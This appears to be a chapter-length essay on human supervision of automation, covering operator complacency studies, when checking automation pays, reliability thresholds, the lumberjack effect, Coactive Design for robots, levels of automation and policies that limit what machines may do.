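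The most important baseline depends on the decision. A hospital choosing whether to buy a diagnostic system for its doctors should compare doctors using it with doctors working as they do now. If the hospital already has the system and is deciding whether a doctor should review every result, it needs to know how the system performs alone. If a doctor usually makes correct results worse, the hospital has a reason to change how she reviews them, perhaps by sending her only the kinds of case where she is more accurate than the system. The hospital can do this only if it knows what those cases are.

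## Why operators stop checking automation that usually works

A doctor who reviews a good diagnostic system's results rarely finds anything to correct. After a few hundred correct results, she may begin to skim them and spend the time on her patients. This is fine if the system almost never fails or its failures do little harm, but it is *complacency* if she checks less than the system's actual failure rate and the stakes warrant.

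### The work that automation leaves behind

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why this problem gets worse as automation improves. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operators usually end up with two jobs, watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and they get little useful practice at either.

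An experienced operator controlling a plant by hand can move it smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching a screen may perform like a novice when something goes wrong and she has to take over, even though the job then requires more skill than usual. She also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators on manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, which nobody can do in an emergency.

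Psychologists have known since about 1950 that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm had to do this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring written logs does little to keep operators attentive, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the company bought a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she also can't verify each decision as it happens. At best, she can judge whether the results seem acceptable.

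Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automation, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Her paper makes an argument but presents little data of its own. It attributes lapses in monitoring largely to boredom, so it does not explain why a busy, alert person would neglect a gauge.

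### Four gauges and two other jobs

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested people who had plenty to do. Their article covers two experiments with 40 participants in all. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described the main one, in which 24 adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks:

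- **Tracking:** keep a moving target in the centre of a window with a joystick.
- **Fuel management:** keep two tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off.
- **System monitoring:** watch four gauges and respond if a pointer drifts away from the centre.

Participants always did the first two tasks by hand, while automation monitored the gauges. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and it corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

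Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions at unpredictable times. The researchers varied how many of them the automation caught:

| Automation | Malfunctions it caught in each block | Malfunctions left for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Varying reliability | 9 and 14 in alternate blocks | 7 and 2 in alternate blocks |

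Participants completed 12 blocks over four sessions. In the last two blocks the researchers switched the automation off altogether, to imitate a total failure.

In the first block, people whose automation had constant reliability and people whose automation varied in reliability did not differ significantly in how many of the automation's misses they detected. In every later block, the varying-reliability group detected significantly more. Its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. After the automation stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group, although the two had performed about equally well in manual practice.

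The 1993 article's other experiment shows that competition for attention was essential. When the gauges were the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability varied. So boredom was not the main cause here. (The sessions lasted 30 minutes, which is about as long as Bainbridge thought a person could watch a quiet display. The result may not hold for a whole shift.)

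Of the three kinds of predictability that matter to an operator, the constant-reliability automation had only one, a steady average error rate. Participants could not foresee which gauge would drift next or which malfunctions the automation would miss. In the missile game, players could tell from the steady error which way to correct the aim. A steady error rate, by contrast, gives an operator reason to settle on some level of checking but doesn't help them decide when to check.

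Parasuraman and his collaborators explained the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and each similar encounter makes that view more fixed. In their account, participants kept checking the automation when its reliability varied because its performance kept contradicting the view they had formed. The low-reliability group saw only blocks with low reliability, yet detected failures no better than the high-reliability group, so it seems unlikely that bad blocks simply taught people to be careful. The change in reliability seems to have mattered more than its level, though with only 24 people spread over these conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between two of them.

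Later work found the same problem beyond these volunteers. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that complacency occurs in both experts and novices, that it appears when other tasks compete for attention, and that practice alone does not remove it. The evidence that varying the automation's reliability affects monitoring is narrower than the evidence that busy people monitor automation poorly.

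### When not checking makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator who divides her attention perfectly between several displays will still sometimes be looking at the wrong one when a failure occurs. We need to know how often she should have looked before we can call her complacent.

Suppose a check takes 1 unit of effort and a missed failure does harm equal to 500 units. If the automation fails once in 1,000 cases, not checking loses an average of 0.5 units per case, which is less than the effort of a check, so checking is not worthwhile. If it fails once in 100 cases, the average loss is 5 units and checking is worthwhile. The break-even failure rate is 1 in 500.

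This assumes that a check always catches the failure. More generally, if *p* is the failure rate and *c* is the share of failures that a check catches, checking pays when

500*pc* > 1.

For a person who catches only half the failures she looks at, checking breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 250. Poor checkers therefore have less reason to check, which is one way that losing skill can make operators less attentive.

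An operator has to estimate the failure rate from experience, and a record of success is weaker evidence than it feels. If a system fails in 1 case in 100, often enough that she ought to check every case, there is still about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that the first 200 cases will all go right. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 500, she would need about 1,500 cases without a failure. She would have to check all of them, because an unchecked failure can look just like a success.

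The failure rate can also change. Tan and colleagues describe silent reliability degradation, in which automation gets worse without announcement and operators have to infer this from a few scattered errors while they keep working. Suppose a software update raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the user spot-checks one case in 20. She will find a failure about once in 2,000 cases. Over that span the system fails about 20 times, and the 19 failures she misses cost 9,500 units. Checking every case would have cost 2,000. Her light checking was sensible before the update, but it also keeps her from noticing that the failure rate has risen.

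Moray and Inagaki's objection seems to apply partly to the gauge experiment, because the participants had some reason to check the gauges less. The researchers told them to focus on tracking and fuel because the automation would handle the gauges, though they also said that it was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it. It may also be rational to check automation more often when its reliability varies, because each check reveals something about its current state.

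Two results are harder to explain as sensible sampling. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block had much more reason to check than people whose automation missed two, yet detection did not differ significantly between them. The varying-reliability group also caught more failures without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management, so the extra vigilance seems to have interfered little with their other tasks. So at least the low-reliability group was probably complacent.

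Detection rates can't show whether operators are checking sensibly, because a person may look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, as the 747 pilots sometimes did with mode annunciations. A better test would be to record what people look at and compare it with how much checking is justified by the failure rate, the effort of checking and the penalty for a missed failure. Researchers could also increase that penalty to see whether people check more. People who sample sensibly should, but those who have stopped thinking about the automation might not.

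In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, and recorded which ones participants opened. Participants generally opened too few. Skipping these checks is more direct evidence of complacency than failing to notice an automation failure, provided that verifying the diagnosis was worth the effort.

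### Drivers, doctors and people who supervise agents

Drivers of partly automated cars seem to misjudge how much supervision the cars need. These cars can steer and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a survey of about 600 regular users of three such systems. Fifty-three per cent of those using General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42 per cent of those using Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent of those using Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

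The large gap between systems suggests that design, marketing or the kind of person who buys each car affects these beliefs. Super Cruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. The survey did not measure how often these people looked away. But a driver can easily go thousands of miles without an event that would correct her belief, and the stakes for her are very different from those in the example above. If a missed failure is as bad as a million glances at the road, glancing is worthwhile unless the chance of a failure is below one in a million.

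Doctors who use AI advice can look at the same images as the AI, but this does not always help them catch its mistakes. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct assessment about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20 per cent of the time and very experienced ones about 45 per cent.

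The tendency to follow bad advice may have little to do with computers in particular. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reading chest X-rays did roughly 40 per cent worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. Both experiments show that people follow bad advice, but neither shows the more specific claim about complacency, that a long record of good advice causes them to do so.

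Shin's own experiments concern omissions, which are especially hard for a supervisor to catch. They used 64 written radiology cases, each containing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. When Shin asked four language models to report all significant findings, they mentioned the second one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the supervisor still faces the same difficulty. She can question a wrong statement when she reads it, but to notice a missing one she has to read the whole case herself, which is nearly as much work as doing the job.

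People who supervise AI agents also check individual actions less as they gain experience, although this is not necessarily complacency. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have learned to watch for signs of trouble instead of approving every step, which would be an improvement. Testing this would require data on how many harmful actions each group let through.

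### Aids that are worse than none

People can rely too heavily on an aid that is usually right, and can keep relying on one that is often wrong. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be to help. They put the threshold at about 70 per cent, below which people did worse with the aid than without it.

Designers often quote this number, so its uncertainty matters. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis for the FAA with a more rigorous method. By the researchers' count, 16 studies had met Wickens and Dixon's criteria, and their own analysis used 12. They estimated the threshold at 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 72 per cent. An aid that is right half the time could therefore be above or below the threshold. The missile game results are consistent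 with this range, since agents that hit about 70 per cent of the missiles on their own improved the result and agents that hit about 30 per cent did not.

A bad aid can do harm even though the person could ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a 2007 paper on cockpit alerts, notes that people may go on depending on an aid after its reliability has fallen below about 75 per cent, even when they would do better without it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which the operators instead made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer's answers only added to their work, and the overall result was worse.

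A reliability figure depends heavily on which cases we count. Suppose an alerting system examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, 10 of which are on course to come too close. It catches 8 of the 10 and gives 12 false alarms. If we count the pairs it correctly ignored, it was right in 986 cases out of 1,000, or 98.6 per cent. If we leave those pairs out, it was right in 8 of 22 cases, or 36 per cent. A controller would see 20 alerts, 12 of them false.

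Rein and colleagues found that the accuracy of Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts between aircraft, depended on how many correctly ignored pairs of aircraft they counted. It was well above the 70 per cent threshold when they counted all of these pairs, and below the whole confidence interval when they counted none. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs were worth counting. A buyer learns almost nothing from comparing a supplier's accuracy figure with the threshold without asking how the supplier calculated it.

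### Good results until the automation fails

Automated systems can differ in how much of a task they do, as well as in how often they are right. A medical system might only draw attention to abnormal symptoms, or it might also combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and give the treatment. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues examined the effects of these differences in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two *degrees of automation*. A higher degree meant the machine did more of the work or did it with less human involvement.

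They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the rank correlation between the degree of automation and each kind of result. A correlation of 1 means that more automation always went with a better result, and −1 means that it always went with a worse one.

| Result | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
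| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Wickens and his collaborators call this the *lumberjack effect*, since taller trees fall harder. The benefit during routine work is well supported. The harm after a failure is less certain, because the evidence comes from nine experiments and a one-sided statistical test for harm. A two-sided test would have given a *p* value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and about 0.10 for awareness.

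The meta-analysis also suggests that the harm is greatest when automation goes from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but this figure appears to come from only two of them, since most did not measure recovery. The idea is still plausible, because someone who chooses the treatment herself has to think about the patient's condition and will have some idea what to do if the system fails.

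Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) looked for the same effects among licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. More automation did not significantly change their workload or harm their performance when something failed, and their awareness of the situation improved. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

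In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automated support itself breaks down or gives wrong instructions. In the simulator, a valve failed to close while the computerised procedures kept working, and working support might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch as the automation increased.

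The point about the valve is persuasive and means the experiment cannot refute the model, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence for the model. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis included few real operators in complex settings, and they regard the question as open for such work. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by the strength of their original conclusions.

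### What gets people to check

Letting people experience automation failures works better than telling them that failures can happen. All the participants in the gauge experiment were told that the automation was not completely reliable, but those whose automation had constant reliability still missed most of the failures that the others caught. Bahner and her colleagues had the aid give some participants a few wrong diagnoses during training. These participants later opened more of the readings they needed to verify its advice, though not all of them. The researchers did not claim that this training would eliminate the risk of following bad advice.

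Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to add failures to the automation during real work to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Simulating failures in training avoids that problem, but only failures that somebody has thought of can be simulated. She also suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, an early version of deliberately handing control back to the operator.

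She advised that automatic systems should be designed to fail obviously. Getting gradually worse under strain, instead of failing all at once, is useful in people, but in a machine it makes a failure harder to notice. Automation can also hide a fault in whatever it controls by correcting for it, as the Comair autopilot did with the effects of the ice. Designers should therefore have the automation monitor its own corrections for unusual trends. Operators would then have less need to keep making checks that rarely find anything.

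Clear written procedures may also help. In AeroSafety World (2010), Hemant Bhana described a survey of 273 pilots at one US airline. The airline's manual had an explicit instruction for both pilots to verify the route in the flight computer, and 89 per cent said they did so at least 86 per cent of the time. The manual contained very little about checking the automation's mode after an interruption. Only 20 per cent reported doing that as often, and 13 per cent said they did it no more than 15 per cent of the time.

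Bhana credits the wording of the manual, but the route is an obvious thing to check, so pilots might have done so without being told. The answers are also self-reported. Three-quarters of these pilots said they almost always monitored the mode when starting a climb or descent, but the eye-tracking study on the 747 found that pilots often failed to verify the modes they had selected. A procedure can make people check more regularly without making them take in what they see, which was Bainbridge's complaint about the log.

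Another option is to give part of the checking to a second machine. In Shin's study, a separate AI critic instructed to look for anything missing restored every omitted finding in a test of 24 cases. Such a critic is cheap to run and does not become less thorough with repetition, and a doctor could read its short list of possible omissions instead of the whole case. But 24 cases are too few to show how often the critic would miss something, and if it usually works, the doctor will have the same reasons to stop checking it.

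## Designing machines that people can redirect

A critic that lists what a diagnostic report left out helps only if the doctor can act on the list. If she must either accept the report or write her own, she can correct it only by taking over the whole job, the poor remedy Woods and Sarter warned about. To give her other options, designers must decide in advance which parts of the machine's work she can change and what she needs to know to change them sensibly.

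In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer a method for making these decisions. They thought that teamwork researchers had given engineers lists of virtues, such as clear roles and effective communication, without explaining how to turn them into a control algorithm or a button. Their method starts from what people and machines need from each other and derives requirements for observability, predictability and directability.

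### What the parties need from each other

*Capacity* is everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. To fetch a can of soda, a robot must be able to reach the refrigerator, open it and recognise the can, and it must have enough battery to get back. If it lacks any of these, it depends on something else to provide what is missing.

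Interdependence is the set of relationships that the parties use to manage their dependence on each other. A relationship is *required* if the work can't go ahead without it, as when a robot can't open the refrigerator and needs a person to do it. It is *opportunistic* if the robot could manage alone but would do better with help, such as being told that the soda is now on the bottom shelf. Warnings, progress reports and remarks such as "It has started to rain" are mostly opportunistic. Johnson and colleagues say that handling opportunistic relationships well often separates great teams from good ones, but they offer this as an observation, without data.

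Each relationship can create further needs. A blind person who gets a guide dog can now navigate, but needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, when a designer adds a camera so that a person can help a robot, someone has to watch the camera feed.

The three requirements apply in both directions, so a robot may also need to observe and predict the person. Johnson and colleagues define directability broadly to include commands, suggestions, and even information that one party gives because it is likely to change what the other does.

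### The interdependence analysis table

Designers work out these needs in a table:

1. Break the task into subtasks, and list the capacities that each one requires.
2. List the possible arrangements, with one party performing the subtask and the others supporting. Then swap the roles.
3. Rate each party's ability to perform or support, using four colours.
4. Choose which relationships the system will serve.
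5. For each of these, work out who must see what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to direct whom.
6. Build something that meets those requirements, and check what it has changed elsewhere in the table.

| Colour | Party performing the subtask | Party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Could make it more reliable |
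| Orange | Can do part of it | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A designer using Fitts's lists would simply assign a green subtask to the robot, but one using this table also has to ask whether anyone could help the robot do it better.

Johnson and colleagues work through an example from a 2001 thesis by the roboticist Terrence Fong. A robot driving across open ground can steer around obstacles, but it sometimes misjudges whether it could drive through one. It might mistake tall grass for rock. They therefore rate the robot yellow for interpreting obstacles, and they also rate the person supporting it yellow, because she could make its interpretation more reliable. If the designer decides to support this relationship, the design must meet three requirements.

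| What has to happen | Requirement | Fong's solution |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the obstacle | Observability | A picture on a handheld computer |
| Her judgement changes what the robot does | Directability | A yes-or-no question whose answer decides the robot's next move |
| She can count on the robot to ask before it goes on | Predictability | The robot asks whenever it is uncertain |

This is much more specific than telling an engineer to make the robot communicate well. But the third row works only if the robot can detect its own uncertainty. If it mistakes a rock for grass with high confidence, it won't ask, and the person won't know that she should have looked. In Fong's system, the robot made the decision itself if nobody answered in time. This keeps the robot moving, but it adds another predictability requirement, because the person needs to know how long she has to answer.

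### A simulated robot and a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had three tasks: walk over mud, hills and debris; connect a hose to a spigot and turn on a valve; and get into a car and drive it. Each team attempted each task five times, with 30 minutes per attempt. DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending less data, to encourage them to make their robots autonomous.

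IHMC chose to involve its operator heavily and accept the penalty for sending more data. It placed first of 26 teams with 52 of 60 possible points, and the runner-up, Worcester Polytechnic Institute, scored 39. The two teams' robots each fell 12 times. IHMC won by completing more of the tasks, although two lower-ranked teams finished with more time left.

For picking up the hose, the table led the team to three different decisions:

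- **Keeping its balance while walking.** The operator could do little to help with a half-second delay, so the team put a lot of work into the robot's walking software.
- **Recognising the hose.** The operator could do this easily. The team did not try to automate it, which saved time when they had only nine months to prepare.
- **Positioning the hand.** Neither the robot nor the operator was fully reliable, so the team let either of them do it and gave each a way to help the other.

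The operator told the robot where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose into place in a three-dimensional model of the scene. As the robot moved, errors in its estimate of its own position made the virtual hose drift away from the real one in the camera picture. The operator could see the drift and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back, so the virtual hose made the robot's estimate both observable and directable. The operator also positioned a virtual arm before the real one moved, and the virtual arm turned red if the robot could not reach that position.

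The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose. They recorded a successful attempt as a script, a fixed sequence of actions, and had the robot play it back. This failed repeatedly. The robot could not detect whether it had grasped the hose, and automatic playback gave the operator no chance to check.

The second version played the script one step at a time and previewed each action. The operator could now see a bad grasp coming, but could respond only by abandoning the script and recording another. The third version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. The previews had made the script observable and predictable, but it became useful only when the team made it directable as well.

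During the five hose runs, the operator used 50 scripts, and only half ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused scripts nine times per run to check them and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered each time.

Each run used about ten scripts, and 16 per cent of scripts failed. If the failures were independent and any one of them could have ruined a run, only about 17 per cent of runs would have succeeded without those recoveries (0.84¹⁰). This rough estimate is too low if some scripts were not essential, but more scripts would also have failed without the operator's corrections.

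### Whether the method explains the win

IHMC was one team with no control group. It may have had better programmers, a better walking algorithm or a more skilled operator, and we can't tell from the scores how much these mattered compared with the design method. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. The other teams' robots also had operators, but the results do not show how those teams divided the work. The script episode is better evidence because the same team tried three versions of the same thing, but Johnson and colleagues published no success rates for the first two.

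The group had already run a controlled experiment on a related question. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, had 24 students at Delft University of Technology play a game with a software agent. The two players collected coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. They could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in their current room. The agent never made a mistake in any task it was given. Every student played with four versions of it:

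1. The student ordered every action, such as entering a room or picking up a block.
2. The agent combined some of these, so that one command sent it to a room and through the door.
3. The agent also chose where to look for a colour.
4. The agent also decided whether to search or deliver, and completed the whole task after a single command.

As the agent's autonomy increased, students found it less demanding to work with but were less aware of what it was doing and would do next. With the fourth version, the two players more often held blocks of the same colour, so one of them was wasting time. The agent also blocked the student's way into a room far more often. When students were asked which version made the best team, 63 per cent chose the third and 17 per cent the fourth.

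The students' average completion times fell from the first version to the third and then rose with the fourth, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that 83 per cent of students (20 of 24) did not get their fastest time with the most autonomous agent. With four versions, however, we would expect 75 per cent (18 students) to be fastest with one of the other three even if autonomy made no difference.

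The experiment gives good evidence that a more autonomous partner can be harder to follow and can get in the way more, but only weak evidence that it slows the team down. It doesn't test Coactive Design, because the researchers deliberately removed all support for coordination except a message when the agent finished a task, and never put any back. The fourth version didn't tell the student which colour the agent was fetching, and it also took away most of the student's ability to direct the agent. Either change could have caused the collisions and duplicated work. A fifth version could have kept the agent fully autonomous but announced the colour it was fetching. If the problems had then disappeared, that would have shown that the missing announcements caused them.

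*RT4T* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) reports a small study of the same game with 12 people in teams of two to eight, who could talk freely. About 60 per cent of what they said was updates on their progress or on where blocks were. They could have finished without these updates, and they gave more of them when the order of the blocks made the players depend on each other more. So people do seem to use opportunistic relationships without anyone telling them to. The study did not compare how well teams performed with and without the updates.

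Later researchers have looked for ways to measure interdependence directly. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) defines it as a pair of actions in which one teammate's action creates conditions that the other's later action needs:

add(*a*ⱼ) ⊆ pre(*a*ᵢ)

Here add(*a*ⱼ) is what the first action makes true, and pre(*a*ᵢ) is what must be true before the second can happen. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the two actions count as linked. The link is constructive only if the onion contributes to the goal and the cooks are not just passing it back and forth. A measure like this could show whether a team uses the relationships that a designer built, but it would miss most spoken updates because no later action strictly requires them.

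IHMC has kept using the approach on real robots. In *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles*, Calvert, Anderson and colleagues (2023) charted how an operator and a humanoid called Nadia approach a task together. Two cells in the chart were red, which showed the team what to build next. The interface could not preview the whole robot standing at its destination, so the operator could not check whether the robot would hit a table. It also could not calculate whether the robot could reach the object from there.

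By September 2026, the scripts had become branching plans that an operator could inspect, pause, run one step at a time and edit while the robot was working. Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2026) report in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* that a robot opened and walked through a push door in 34 seconds. It also sorted six balls by colour in 45 seconds while a person interfered. An expert operator could create a new door behaviour from scratch in under two hours of active work. The plan runs on the robot itself, so the robot can continue or stop in a controlled way if the operator's interface crashes.

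These competitive results show that a robot can be highly directable without being slow. But Calvert and colleagues compared their times with other laboratories' published figures rather than running the rival systems themselves. We also cannot infer much from an expert's two hours about how long a newcomer would need.

Outside IHMC, *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* scores the table's colours from 3 for green to 0 for red and adds up the scores for each team member. This makes candidates easy to compare, but it brings back some of the problems of Fitts's lists. A robot that scores 3, 3, 3 and 0 on four functions has the same total as one that scores 2, 2, 2 and 3, even though the first cannot do one of the functions at all and the second can do all of them but sometimes needs help. The total hides this difference, which the designer needs to know about.

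### The dispute over levels of automation

Many designers use *levels of automation*, a scale from fully manual to fully automatic, to describe how people and machines share work. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known version in 1978, for remotely operated undersea robots. At the bottom, the person does everything. In the middle, the machine may suggest an action or carry one out once the person approves. At the top, the machine decides everything and ignores the person. A later version lets designers choose a separate level for each stage of a task, from gathering information to acting on it.

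The scale describes mainly who does what, which limits its use for designing machines that people can redirect. In the blocks game, a fully autonomous agent that announced its colour would be at the same level as a silent one but much easier to work with.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who ran the nuclear simulator study that challenged the lumberjack effect, think the scale also predicts performance poorly in complex work. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they looked separately at the four experiments in the lumberjack meta-analysis whose participants were not students. More automation went with better routine performance in one experiment, worse performance in another, and no clear difference in the other two.

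They also describe practitioners abandoning the scale. Several airlines dropped policies that set strict levels because pilots can combine the autopilot, flight directors and autothrottle in ways that cannot be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Even Sheridan, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, says that a science of dividing functions between people and automation may be unachievable, and that large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

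Wickens (2017) defends the scale in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that researchers can address some of the criticisms by simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others. David Kaber, whose article opened the journal issue in which many of these researchers debated the subject, would keep both approaches. In his 2019 talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, he recommended using levels early, when designers are comparing broad concepts, and Coactive Design later, for detailed design and prototype testing.

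That reply seems sensible. A designer needs to know what each party can do and how the work will flow to fill in an interdependence table, and early in a project nobody may know these things yet. A scale of levels is crude, but she can use it at the first meeting to ask whether the machine should recommend an action or take it, and what happens if it fails. Johnson and colleagues themselves used Sheridan and Verplank's scale in 2012 to rank their four agents.

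The weak evidence for levels of automation in complex work does not strengthen the evidence for Coactive Design. Levels have at least generated predictions that experiments could contradict. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that fixating on teamwork or trust could narrow designers' options just as levels did. A designer can reasonably use levels to describe a system, but two systems at the same level may not be equally easy to supervise or correct.

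### Policies as standing directions

A person who directs a machine one action at a time has to be watching it. She can also direct it in advance by setting a *policy*, a changeable limit enforced by separate software, of the kind Klein and colleagues suggested.

For the hospital delivery robot, one policy might be "Do not use the east lift between two and four o'clock", because porters need it for patients coming back from surgery. If the robot plans a route through that lift at half past two, a separate program checks the plan against the current policies and blocks it before the robot moves. The robot then has to find another route or ask for help. If surgery finishes early, the nurse in charge can remove the policy, and the robot can use the lift again at once without anyone reprogramming it.

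The robot is able to use the lift throughout, but its permission to do so changes. Johnson and colleagues also separate permission from ability, treating permissions and prohibitions as part of the relationship between the parties rather than part of a machine's capacity. The distinction is useful to a designer because problems with ability and permission need different remedies. A robot that can't work the lift needs better hardware or a helper, while one that uses it at the wrong time may need only a rule.

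Policies also make machines more predictable. A nurse may not know which route the robot will take, but if she trusts the enforcement, she knows it won't be in the east lift at three. This is especially useful when an agent's methods vary from task to task. A manager who can't predict how a software agent will book a trip can still rely on a spending limit, as long as the payment system enforces it and the agent can't change it.

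Policies have drawbacks. A policy that someone set last week and forgot can act like a hidden mode, and staff will wonder why the robot keeps taking the long way round. They need to see which policies are in force and which one has just blocked an action. A policy also covers only what its writer thought of, so a robot barred from the east lift might block the corridor outside it instead.

Someone also has to decide who may change the policies. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) criticises Coactive Design for neglecting robustness and security. This matters because any channel that lets a nurse redirect the robot might also let an intruder redirect it. A designer could add a column to the table listing who must *not* be able to direct each action.

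### How much direction is enough

Johnson and colleagues want designers to make a machine only observable, predictable and directable enough to support the relationships the designers have chosen. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and every new control takes time to build, takes up space on the screen and may disturb other parts of the system.

More human direction can make the results worse. In a hypothetical run, Fong's robot meets 100 obstacles and would judge 90 correctly on its own. It is unsure about 20, which include 8 of its 10 mistakes, and the person helping it is right 95 per cent of the time. If the robot asked for and followed the person's judgement on only those 20, it would get 97 obstacles right on average, compared with 95 if it did so on all 100.

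| When the robot asks | Questions | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 90 |
| When it is unsure | 20 | 97 |
| Every time | 100 | 95 |

Asking the person every time gives her complete control over the decision, but she now overrules some correct judgements and has five times as many questions to answer. If she were right 99 per cent of the time, the 80 extra questions would raise the number of correct judgements from about 98 to 99. That might be worthwhile if a mistake would wreck the robot, but probably not otherwise. In an early experiment on who should schedule a team's work, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) found that a robot could do some or all of the scheduling better than a human worker. This is another reason not to give people control over everything by default.

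Designers can't easily know in advance how much control people will need, and how often people use a control is a poor guide. In the hose runs of the Virtual Robotics Challenge, the operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands through the virtual arm, which was far easier than moving the robot's joints one at a time. Yet the team would have failed three of the five runs without the joint controls, which a designer simplifying the interface might well have removed.

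## Letting the person or the machine change who does what

The operator in the hose runs could fall back on the joint controls when the virtual arm was not enough, because both were available throughout. Other systems let a whole task pass back and forth between the person and the machine during the work. The machine decides when this happens in *adaptive automation*, and the operator decides in *adaptable automation*.

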